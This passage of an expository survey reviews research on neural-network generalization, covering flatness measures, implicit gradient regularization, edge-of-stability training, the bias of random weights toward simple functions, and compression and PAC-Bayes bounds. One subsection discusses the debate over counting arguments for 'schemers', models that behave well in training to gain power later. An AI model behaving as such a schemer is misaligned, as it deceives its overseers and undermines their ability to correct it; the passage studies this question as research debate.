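| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |

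A correlation of 0.484 means that the best measure ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. The spectral bound ranked only about 23% correctly, which is worse than chance. These scores are the strongest evidence for flatness from a large comparison, but they are averages and can hide cases where a measure consistently fails.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore looked at the worst case. They compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as four layers against five, and discarded pairs whose difference in generalization was within the noise. For each of their 24 measures, there was at least one such change for which the measure wrongly predicted, every time, whether generalization would improve or worsen. A flatness measure scaled to the weights did well when depth rose from three layers to four, but failed completely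 from four to five. Requiring success under every change is a severe test. A real cause could fail it if another cause outweighed it, but a complete theory of generalization would have to pass.

Both studies used fairly small convolutional networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on transformers and larger data sets. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Across the paper's experiments, sharpness tended to vary with training settings such as the step size, which could help or harm accuracy depending on the task. Sharper networks often did better on images that differed systematically from the training data. These results count heavily against flatness as a general predictor, because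 rescaling cannot explain them.

### The penalty hidden in a finite step

Step size affects which minimum training finds even without noise. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that gradient descent with step size $h$ approximately follows gradient flow on a different loss,

$$\tilde E(\theta) = E(\theta) + \frac h4\,\lVert\nabla E(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The derivation compares one step with the smooth path it replaces.

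1. Gradient flow obeys $\theta' = -\nabla E$. Differentiating again gives $\theta'' = H\nabla E$, where $H$ is the Hessian. After time $h$, the flow has therefore moved by $-h\nabla E + \tfrac{h^2}{2}H\nabla E$, plus terms of order $h^3$.
2. A gradient descent step moves by exactly $-h\nabla E$, so it leaves out the second term.
3. Look for a corrected flow $\theta' = -\nabla E + h f_1$ that matches the step. The correction adds $h^2 f_1$ to the movement, and this must cancel the second term, so $f_1 = -\tfrac12 H\nabla E$.
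4. The gradient of $\lVert\nabla E\rVert^2$ is $2H\nabla E$. The correction is therefore $-\tfrac14\nabla\lVert\nabla E\rVert^2$, which is what the extra term in $\tilde E$ produces.

The mismatch per step falls from order $h^2$ to order $h^3$. The extra term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't change which solutions are perfect fits. It does change the path training takes, and therefore which perfect fit training reaches.

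In the two-weight example, the modified loss is $E\,\big(1+\tfrac h2(a^2+b^2)\big)$, which penalizes $a^2+b^2$, the sharpness at the end of training. Gradient flow from $(4,1)$ keeps $a^2-b^2$ at 15 and ends at $(3.88, 0.26)$, with sharpness 15.1. Gradient descent with $h = 0.1$ multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-h^2(1-ab)^2$ at every step. From the same start it ends at $(3.64, 0.27)$, with sharpness 13.3.

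Barrett and Dherin found that larger steps led to flatter solutions and lower test error in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Explicitly adding the penalty to the loss also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, which supports the idea that the penalty itself plays a causal role. The penalty does not help training escape a local minimum, so it differs from the mechanism Keskar and colleagues proposed for noise.

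### Adding random batches

With random batches, each step uses the gradient $g_k$ of one batch. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) notes that such a step follows the loss of that batch plus $\tfrac h4\lVert g_k\rVert^2$. Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out the combined effect of a pass through the data in random order. Averaged over batches, the penalty is

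$$\frac h4\,\overline{\lVert g_k\rVert^2} = \frac h4\,\lVert\nabla E\rVert^2 + \frac h4\,\overline{\lVert g_k-\nabla E\rVert^2}.$$

The first term on the right is the full-batch penalty, and the second measures how much the gradients differ between batches. Suppose two batches have slopes of 2 and −2 with respect to some weight. The full gradient is zero, so the full-batch penalty is too, but the second term is still $h$. SGD therefore favours places where the loss is low on every batch.

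The disagreement between batches of size $B$ shrinks roughly like $1/B$, so the second term depends on $h/B$. Doubling both the batch size and the step size leaves it unchanged. This offers one reason why increasing the step size along with the batch size preserved accuracy on ImageNet. Smith and colleagues confirmed that adding the penalty explicitly can improve test accuracy. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies the same kind of analysis to Adam and a related optimizer, RMSProp.

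### The edge of stability

This analysis requires steps that are small relative to the curvature. In a direction with curvature $S$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta S$. The distance shrinks if $S$ is below $2/\eta$, but if $S$ is above it, the weights overshoot the minimum by more each time. At $\eta S = 2$ the factor is −1, so the weights jump back and forth. The modified flow gives a factor of $e^{-4}$, about 0.018, so it does not capture the oscillation.

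Cohen and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that sharpness rises during full-batch training until it reaches the threshold of $2/\eta$, although textbooks advise staying safely below it. For a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200. The weights then begin to oscillate, but training neither diverges nor jumps to a much flatter region. Sharpness hovers around the threshold, while the loss goes up and down but falls in the long run. When Cohen and colleagues reduced the step size partway through training, sharpness immediately began to rise towards the new, higher threshold.

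The two-weight example shows part of this behaviour. With a step size of 0.1 the threshold is 20, and the perfect fit $(5, 0.2)$ has a sharpness of 25. When gradient descent starts next to it, at $(5, 0.21)$, it moves away in growing oscillations. The loss climbs from 0.001 to about 8 before training settles at another perfect fit, with a sharpness of about 13. This is well below the threshold, whereas real networks end just under it. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out this difference for similar models and construct a simple function on which training does end with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$.

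Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained in 2022 how oscillation can limit sharpness. In 2024 Jeremy Cohen, Damian and colleagues developed the idea into a "central flow", a smooth path that follows the average position of the oscillating weights.

1. Write the weights as $w + xu$, where $w$ is the average position, $u$ is the sharpest direction, and $x$ swings around zero with mean square $\sigma^2$.
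2. Expand the gradient around $w$. The term proportional to $x$ averages out over the swings, but the term proportional to $x^2$ does not, and it points in the direction in which the sharpness $S$ increases fastest.
3. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the average position follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w) - \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w).$$

4. If the swings grow, the second term lowers the sharpness, and the swings then shrink. The central flow therefore sets $\sigma^2$ to the value that holds $S$ at $2/\eta$, which is $\sigma^2 = -2\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla S/\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2$.

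The derivation is informal, but the resulting paths closely matched those of real networks in the accompanying experiments. Theorists are still working towards rigorous accounts, and *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) is one such attempt.

If training ends at the edge of stability, the step size largely determines the final sharpness. This may partly explain why Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness correlated more strongly with the step size than with test error, although they measured a different kind of sharpness and trained most of their networks on random batches.

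### Whether noise and flatness are needed

Jonas Geiping, Micah Goldblum and colleagues tested in 2021 whether networks need noisy gradients to generalize. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 using every training image at every step. With the usual settings, this full-batch training did much worse than SGD. They then trained for more steps, limited the length of the gradient, and added a penalty on the size of the gradients, like the one that SGD applies implicitly. With these changes, full-batch training matched SGD, with a test accuracy above 95%.

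Noise is therefore not necessary for good generalization on this kind of problem, which agrees with Neyshabur and colleagues' earlier full-batch runs. Noise is still useful because SGD reaches the same accuracy with less tuning and far less computation. The result comes from training with many passes over a small data set, so it does not settle what noise does for language models that see most of their training text only once.

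The main evidence that flatness causes generalization comes from interventions. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low under the worst small perturbation of its weights, usually improves accuracy, as do explicit gradient penalties. But these methods change more than the final sharpness, so their success does not prove that flatness is the reason.

Recent tests have made the causal claim harder to defend. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures computed from trained weights are fragile. One widely used flatness measure took nearly the same values on MNIST, a set of clothing images and CIFAR-10, though the networks' test errors differed greatly. It therefore cannot explain why some data are harder to learn than others. A measure based on the share of random weight settings that fit the data did vary with this difficulty.

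Zhang and Louis also demonstrated the rescaling objection with a training procedure. In networks whose outputs don't depend on the scale of their weights, they matched ordinary training with a run in which the step size grows exponentially and weight decay changes to compensate. The two networks compute the same function at every step, but measures that depend on the size of the weights can differ between them by orders of magnitude. Adaptive sharpness is designed to avoid this problem by being scale-invariant, but it failed to predict test error among the ImageNet transformers. As of 2026, flatness looks more like a frequent by-product of training settings that improve generalization than a general cause of it.

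## Whether random weights already favour simple functions

A threshold unit with one binary input $x$ outputs 1 if $wx+b$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so it can compute all four functions of one bit: always 0, always 1, copy the input, or reverse it. Suppose $w$ and $b$ are drawn independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero. The output at $x=0$ depends on the sign of $b$, and the output at $x=1$ on the sign of $w+b$. In the $(w,b)$ plane, the lines $b=0$ and $w+b=0$ cross at 45 degrees, so the two signs agree in two wedges of 135 degrees and differ in two wedges of 45 degrees. The joint distribution is the same in every direction, so each constant function has probability $135/360 = 3/8$ and each of the other two has probability $1/8$.

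Suppose the label at $x=0$ is 1. Half of all draws fit this label, and three quarters of those compute "always 1". A unit drawn at random from the ones that fit therefore predicts 1 at $x=1$ with probability $3/4$, without any training algorithm. If the four functions were equally likely, this probability would be $1/2$.

This preference helps only if constant functions are common among the problems to be solved. It also depends on how the input is coded. With inputs of $-1$ and $+1$, the signs of $b-w$ and $b+w$ are independent, all four functions have probability $1/4$, and the preference disappears.

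If random weights in large networks strongly favour functions that suit real data, then almost any method that fits the training data perfectly should find a function that generalises well. The architecture would explain most of the inductive bias, and gradient descent would mainly make the search fast.

### A learning curve fixed before learning

Physicists working on neural networks had this idea around 1990. *Predictions and Generalization in Layered Networks* (1989) treated learning as a problem about a statistical ensemble of networks with the same structure. *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990) considered all possible settings of a network's weights to find the probability of each mapping the network can compute.

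Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, applied the same approach to generalization. They went through an ensemble of networks with binary weights on a simple Boolean problem. Let $g$ be a network's generalization ability, the probability that it answers correctly on a random input, and let $\rho_0(g)$ be the distribution of $g$ over all weight settings before training. A network with ability $g$ fits $m$ independent examples with probability $g^m$. Among the networks that fit, the average ability is therefore about

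$$G_m = \frac{\int g^{m+1}\rho_0(g)\,dg}{\int g^{m}\rho_0(g)\,dg}.$$

The formula gives the whole learning curve from $\rho_0$, which is fixed before training. It is approximate because it replaces the average over training sets of a ratio with a ratio of averages.

Good functions can be extremely rare before training and still make up most of the perfect fits. If one weight setting in a thousand computes the right function and the others do no better than guessing between two labels, about one in a thousand of the others will still fit ten examples. A setting chosen at random from all those that fit then has an even chance of being right. After 20 examples, that chance is 99.9%. Each halving of the initial share requires only one more example to reach even odds, so a share of $10^{-30}$ needs only about 100 examples.

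Going through every setting is possible only for tiny networks, since 100 binary weights already have about $10^{30}$ settings. Later researchers had to sample.

### The map from weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied what they called the parameter-function map, which assigns to each setting of a network's weights the function the network computes. Drawing the weights at random gives a prior over functions, where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute $f$.

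Their main test used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to $10^{10}$ random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The probability of the function ranked $r$ by frequency was close to

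$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r},$$

a form of Zipf's law with no adjustable constants. By this formula the most common function has a probability of about 1%. If the law holds for every rank, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The sample could check only about the first ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation.

The most probable functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity by writing a function's outputs on all 128 inputs as a string of bits and computing the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low if the string repeats earlier patterns. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, gave similar results. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference for this ReLU network.

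An argument from information theory explains why probable functions should be simple. If the map itself has a short description, one can identify a function by describing the map and then using a code based on the probabilities, which takes about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. A probable function therefore cannot need a long description. In the approximate form that Valle Pérez and colleagues used,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

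where $\tilde K$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map. The bound doesn't prove that a map is biased at all, since a map that makes every function equally probable also satisfies it, as the threshold unit with inputs $-1$ and $+1$ does. If there is a bias, however, the bound says that it must favour simple functions.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also bounded the expected error of a learner that picks at random among the weight settings that fit the training data. The bound is roughly $\ln(1/P(S))/m$, where $P(S)$ is the share of random weights that fit all $m$ training labels. This share is MacKay's evidence for a model that accepts only perfect fits. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 images sorted into two classes, the bound was 13.4% on MNIST and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, while the true errors were 2.3% and 32.0%. The CIFAR-10 bound is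 barely better than guessing, but the bounds rose and fell with the true errors.

These figures come from approximating the finite network with a Gaussian process, then approximating the probabilities that process gives. The boldest assumption is that training finds each function that fits the training data perfectly about as often as random sampling would. Valle Pérez and colleagues found fairly close agreement between training and random sampling on the seven-input problem, but they had to use variants of SGD because plain SGD did not reach zero training error.

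### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested that assumption on larger networks. In their main experiment, they used 10,000 MNIST images to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it a million times from different random weights, stopping each run at the first pass with no training errors. They then drew a million samples from the posterior of the matching Gaussian process, which approximates drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the training data. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images. This allows $2^{100}$ possible functions, about $10^{30}$, so an unbiased learner would almost never find the same one twice.

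SGD and the Gaussian process nevertheless found largely the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and the two methods' probabilities for these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other optimizers, for convolutional networks on images of clothing, and for a recurrent network on film reviews.

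Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because two methods that each mislabel fewer than two images in a hundred must agree on nearly all the labels. It is more informative that they also agree on which mistakes are likely. Mingard and colleagues noticed that the chance of an error varied greatly between images, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. Much of the agreement may therefore mean that the same images are hard for both methods, to about the same degree.

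Mingard and colleagues offer only a heuristic explanation for why following a gradient should resemble sampling. If one function takes up vastly more of weight space than another, more starting points probably lead to it. They compare this to evolution, where the shapes of RNA molecules found in nature tend to be those that many random sequences produce. The argument requires very large differences in volume, and an experiment with wrong labels supports this. When they randomized 20% of the training labels, which makes the posterior much less concentrated, the average error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions found by both methods now accounted for only 24.3% of the SGD runs.

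Even with clean labels, training settings mattered. With the Adam optimizer and a different loss function, the error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order because they treat why networks generalize at all as a separate question from how to make them generalize better. The differences are small compared with the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, but an error rate that more than doubles would matter to an engineer.

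### Changing the prior

SGD and the prior could still agree only because some other property of networks makes both prefer good functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the same Oxford group therefore changed the prior to see how this affected generalization. They used deep tanh networks because the bias of ReLU networks hardly depends on the size of the random weights. The networks had ten layers of 40 tanh units, and the group tested them on seven-input Boolean functions while raising the standard deviation of the weights, $\sigma_w$, from 1 to 8.

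They trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. For simple target functions, the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ generalized much better than those with $\sigma_w = 8$. For very complex targets, both did poorly.

The surprising part is that the prior at $\sigma_w = 8$ still strongly favours simple functions. The simplest ones are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly like $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, all the functions of complexity $K$ together have a probability proportional to

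$$2^K\cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the bias toward simple functions exactly offsets the growing number of functions at higher complexity, so every level of complexity is equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a level 100 bits higher is about 1,000 times as likely. The networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ were close to the balanced case. At $\sigma_w = 8$, the bias was too weak to offset the growing number of functions, and random weights mostly produced complex functions.

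To predict the outcome of training, the researchers multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, averaged over the five functions at that level with the lowest error $\varepsilon$. This is the factor $g^m$ from Schwartz and colleagues. The prediction matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that networks learned, across different targets, amounts of data and values of $\sigma_w$.

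Changing $\sigma_w$ also changes where training starts, and Woodworth and colleagues found that large initial weights can harm generalization by keeping a network in the kernel regime. But the prediction works even though it doesn't depend on the path of training, so the prior seems to explain most of the difference on this small problem. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger $\sigma_w$ also gave more complex random functions and higher test error, but the evidence there is only a correlation because those networks were too large for the full calculation.

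### Training by guessing

A more direct way to remove gradient descent is to draw random weights until a network fits every training example. In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tried this "guess and check" method in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, along with other searches that use no gradients. With very few training examples, the resulting networks were about as accurate on test data as networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis: among weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy a much larger volume than those that don't.

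Teney and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift* (2024), attribute the success of random sampling to the architecture. They could reproduce it with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. Their explanation is that an ordinary network with random weights nearly always computes a simple function, and simple functions that fit the data tend to predict well.

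In 2021, Ryan Theisen and colleagues studied simpler models for which they could calculate the distribution of test error over all classifiers that fit the training data perfectly. For linear classifiers and classifiers with random fixed features, test errors clustered around a small typical value. Classifiers that fit the training data perfectly but had much higher test error existed, but were extremely rare. Since these models don't learn features, the result leaves open whether the same holds in deep networks.

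In 2024, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a theorem for deep networks, assuming that a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels without noise and that each weight can take only $Q$ different values. The core of the argument is short for a fully connected student of width $W$ and depth $D$ and a teacher of width $w$ and the same depth.

1. The student computes the teacher's function if $w$ units in each layer copy the teacher's and ignore all the other units. This fixes about $wW$ weights per layer and leaves the rest free.
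2. Random weights therefore compute the teacher's function with probability at least $p = Q^{-k}$, where $k$ is about $wWD$.
3. A function with error above $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. On average, bad functions that fit thus take up at most a share $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ of weight space.
4. Copies of the teacher always fit, so the chance that a random perfect fit is bad is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$. This becomes small once $n$ exceeds $(k\ln Q)/\varepsilon$.

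With a student of width 1,000 and a teacher of width 10, the first step fixes 10,000 weights per layer instead of a million, so the student needs a hundredth as many examples. A learner that ignores simplicity when it chooses among weight settings still favours functions that need few of its weights.

The argument fails for continuous weights, because the copies need some weights to be exactly zero, which has probability zero. Madhow and Wang repaired it in *Deep lifts* (2026) by showing that near-copies also take up enough space. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data closely enough, a random perfect fit has an error of order $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors. They also allowed for wrong labels by imagining a small network with a narrow spike attached at each mislabelled point.

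Neither version explains why wider networks often do better, since both require more examples as $W$ grows. The guarantee is even weaker when a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, because Madhow and Wang then bound the error by roughly $W\epsilon$, even with plentiful data. At a width of 1,000, that bound is useless once more than about one label in a thousand is wrong, whereas the wide networks of Neyshabur and colleagues still worked with 5% of labels wrong.

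### Where gradient descent does better

Guess and check soon becomes too slow as the number of training examples grows. A function chosen at random has about a one in four billion chance of fitting 32 binary labels. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein therefore used at most 32 examples and two classes. They compared random networks that fitted the data with networks trained by SGD without augmentation or weight decay, and they varied width and depth separately.

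Peleg and Hein found that wider networks generalized better when trained by SGD, but not when found by guessing, so they attributed the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks generalized worse under both methods, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. They also argued that Chiang and colleagues had gotten good results from guessing because of how they initialized the networks and normalized the loss.

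*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) supports the finding about width with a proof that guess and check generalizes worse in one model, matrix factorization, as width increases. The entries in the product of two wide random matrices become nearly independent, so the observed entries carry almost no information about the missing ones. Neal had noticed the same effect in wide networks with several outputs. Gradient descent from small weights can still find a low-rank matrix. The paper also proved that guessing improves with depth, contrary to what Peleg and Hein found in their classifiers, so the effect of depth seems to depend on the problem.

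Thirty-two examples may be too few to judge the volume hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used up to 600 images in ten classes and networks with 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics instead of waiting for random guesses to succeed. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and favours combinations of training and test accuracy that it has rarely visited. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the corrections needed to achieve this can be used to calculate how many weight settings produce each combination. Some runs took more than three weeks.

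The table gives test accuracy for their basic network. A typical random fit is a weight setting with no training errors and the most common test accuracy among all such settings.

| Data | Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
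| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the training set grows, gradient descent's advantage in accuracy over the typical random fit shrinks from 30 to 14 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The trend is less clear when measured by errors. On MNIST, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The shrinking gap in accuracy may partly reflect both methods approaching 100%.

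Width also had a different effect here than in Peleg and Hein's experiments, with typical random fits more accurate in the wider network in five of six comparisons. With still more data, Yang and colleagues estimated that in many models most low-loss weight settings do at least as well as carefully tuned SGD. Pakman and colleagues note that in one of Yang and colleagues' examples this effect vanished once the network was wide enough.

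For a network too large to sample, one can try to measure the volume of the region around a trained solution. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose moved from the trained weights in random directions and recorded how far they could go before the network's behaviour changed too much. If that distance is $r$ and there are $d$ weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^d$. This average is very hard to estimate because small differences in $r$ have enormous effects. With a million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further counts about $10^{4321}$ times as much, so a sample of ordinary directions misses nearly all the volume. Scherlis and Belrose used gradient information to find the long directions, and concluded that earlier methods had underestimated volumes by millions of orders of magnitude.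 Their method reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

They found that regions of badly generalizing behaviour were smaller, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But a region around one solution contains only some of the weights that compute similar functions, and the remaining error could differ between the regions compared. The probabilities are also so small that nobody could find such a network by guessing. Gradient descent is therefore needed to find one, even if it adds little to the preference.

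### Whether most perfect fits overfit

Neyshabur and colleagues claimed in 2014 that most global minima of large networks overfit badly. This is true if each function is counted once, since only about one in $10^{25}$ of the $2^{100}$ ways to label 100 test images with two classes makes three mistakes or fewer. But a global minimum is a setting of the weights, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

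Whether the claim holds for weights depends on how one measures their share and on the amount of data. The set of weights that fit the data perfectly usually has infinite volume, so "most" has no meaning until one chooses a distribution over the weights. In a deep tanh network, a wide distribution favours complex functions. In an experiment by Pakman and colleagues, the typical random fit to 30 MNIST images got 71.5% of new images wrong, which matches the 2014 description. With 600 images, it got 25% wrong.

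The 2014 claim could still be right, because typical perfect fits might get worse as networks get wider. They do in matrix factorization, which Neyshabur and colleagues used as their analogy. To settle the question, researchers would have to estimate the accuracy of typical perfect fits at several widths, with continuous weights of a realistic size and thousands of training images. If that accuracy rises with width, as it does under SGD, the claim is wrong for ordinary networks. If it falls, the optimizer explains why large networks work.

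### Counting arguments about scheming

The difference between counting functions and measuring weight space also matters in a dispute about AI safety. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. One argument he considered is that almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. Schemers would then outnumber non-schemers among the possible models that do well. Carlsmith relied mainly on a looser version, which doesn't treat all goals as equally likely but still gives scheming substantial probability because so many goals lead to it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks always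 overfit, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. Because networks do generalize, Belrose and Pope concluded that such counts provide no evidence of scheming.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the overfitting argument fails because it counts functions. He argued that counting weight settings or programs gives simple functions more weight and correctly predicts generalization, but leaves open whether schemers are simple. The experiments with random weights support Belrose and Pope against any argument that treats all functions as equally likely, but they don't refute a count weighted by volume or show whether such a count would favour schemers. Mingard and colleagues, for example, identified a function by its labels on test images, so a schemer and an honest model that gave the same answers on every test would have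 counted as the same function. The looser version of Carlsmith's argument depends on how training shapes goals, which none of these experiments measured.

### From small classifiers to larger networks

The evidence that SGD resembles random sampling comes mostly from two-class problems with at most 100 test examples. Extending it to larger test sets takes far more compute, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed. The comparison also relies on Gaussian processes, which don't learn features. This hardly matters on MNIST, where Lee and colleagues found that Gaussian processes and fully connected networks perform almost equally well. But on problems where learned features give finite networks a clear advantage, an infinite-width prior cannot explain it.

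The bias of random weights is therefore most convincing as an explanation of why ordinary networks do far better than chance on simple data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* claims no more than this. It acknowledges that SGD probably makes feature learning possible, which probably helps networks outperform other methods on large data sets, and that much of the recent progress in large language models likely comes from biases that the optimizer adds. A prior that favours simple functions also does not explain why simple functions should suit real data.

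## Compression bounds and the dispute over Occam's razor

If a network fits its training data and has a short enough description relative to the number of examples, it will very probably do well on new data from the same source. This theorem doesn't assume that the world is simple. Since 2017, theorists have used it and related theorems to prove the first informative guarantees for large networks. They disagree about whether such guarantees explain why networks generalize.

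### The Occam bound

Take a countable set of hypotheses, which may be infinite. Before seeing the data, give each hypothesis $h$ a probability $P(h)$, so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the error rate of $h$ on $n$ independent training examples and $R(h)$ its true risk. Wilson gives a short proof of the bound:

1. For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that $R(h)$ exceeds $\hat R(h)$ by $t$ or more to $e^{-2nt^2}$.
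2. Allow a total failure probability of $\delta$ and divide it among the hypotheses in proportion to $P(h)$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2} = \delta P(h)$ gives each hypothesis its own allowance, $t(h) = \sqrt{(\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac1\delta)/2n}$.
3. The chance that any hypothesis exceeds its allowance is at most $\sum_h \delta P(h) \le \delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the limit therefore holds for all hypotheses at once, including whichever one training picks.

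Now write the hypotheses in a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The codeword lengths $\ell(h)$ then satisfy $\sum_h 2^{-\ell(h)} \le 1$, so $2^{-\ell(h)}$ can serve as $P(h)$, and

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ell(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a network compressed to 8,000 bits has a gap of at most 24 percentage points. A network with 1.65 million weights, stored uncompressed at 32 bits each, takes 52.8 million bits, and the bound on its gap is about 1,900 percentage points.

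The bound reaches 100 points when the network takes up about 144,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per example. Listing the labels for ten equally common classes takes 3.3 bits per example, so for a perfect fit to such data, the bound is informative only if the network takes up fewer bits than the labels. No code can shorten random labels on average, so the bound gives no guarantee for a network that has memorized them. The bound therefore passes the test that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021.

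The bound holds for any code that the theorist chooses before seeing the training data, though a badly chosen code makes it loose.

### From randomized networks to compressed files

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument to continuous weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Instead of one network, they concern a distribution $Q$ over weights, from which one draws fresh weights for every prediction. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, David McAllester introduced them in the late 1990s, after a preliminary bound much like the one above. In one version, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

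$$\mathbb E_Q[R] \le \mathbb E_Q[\hat R] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

The distribution $P$ must not depend on the training data, but $Q$ may depend on them in any way. The Kullback–Leibler term is the description length that Hinton and van Camp derived for noisy weights, so it is low if many weight settings near the trained one work about equally well. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one hypothesis $h$ from a countable set, the term becomes $\ln(1/P(h))$, as in the Occam bound.

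Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied this to networks with many more weights than examples. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then placed a Gaussian around the weights that SGD had found, with a separate width for each weight, and adjusted its centre and widths by gradient descent to lower the bound. They centred $P$ on the random starting weights, so the penalty in the bound depended on how far the weights had moved.

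For a network with 471,000 weights, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.016 bits per weight. The bound on the randomized network's error was 16.1%, and its measured error was 3.4%. The formula above would give a bound of about 24%, but Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version, which helps most when the training error is small. Six networks with up to 2.4 million weights had bounds between 16.1% and 22.3%, so the bound grew slowly with size. On random labels, the KL divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was useless.

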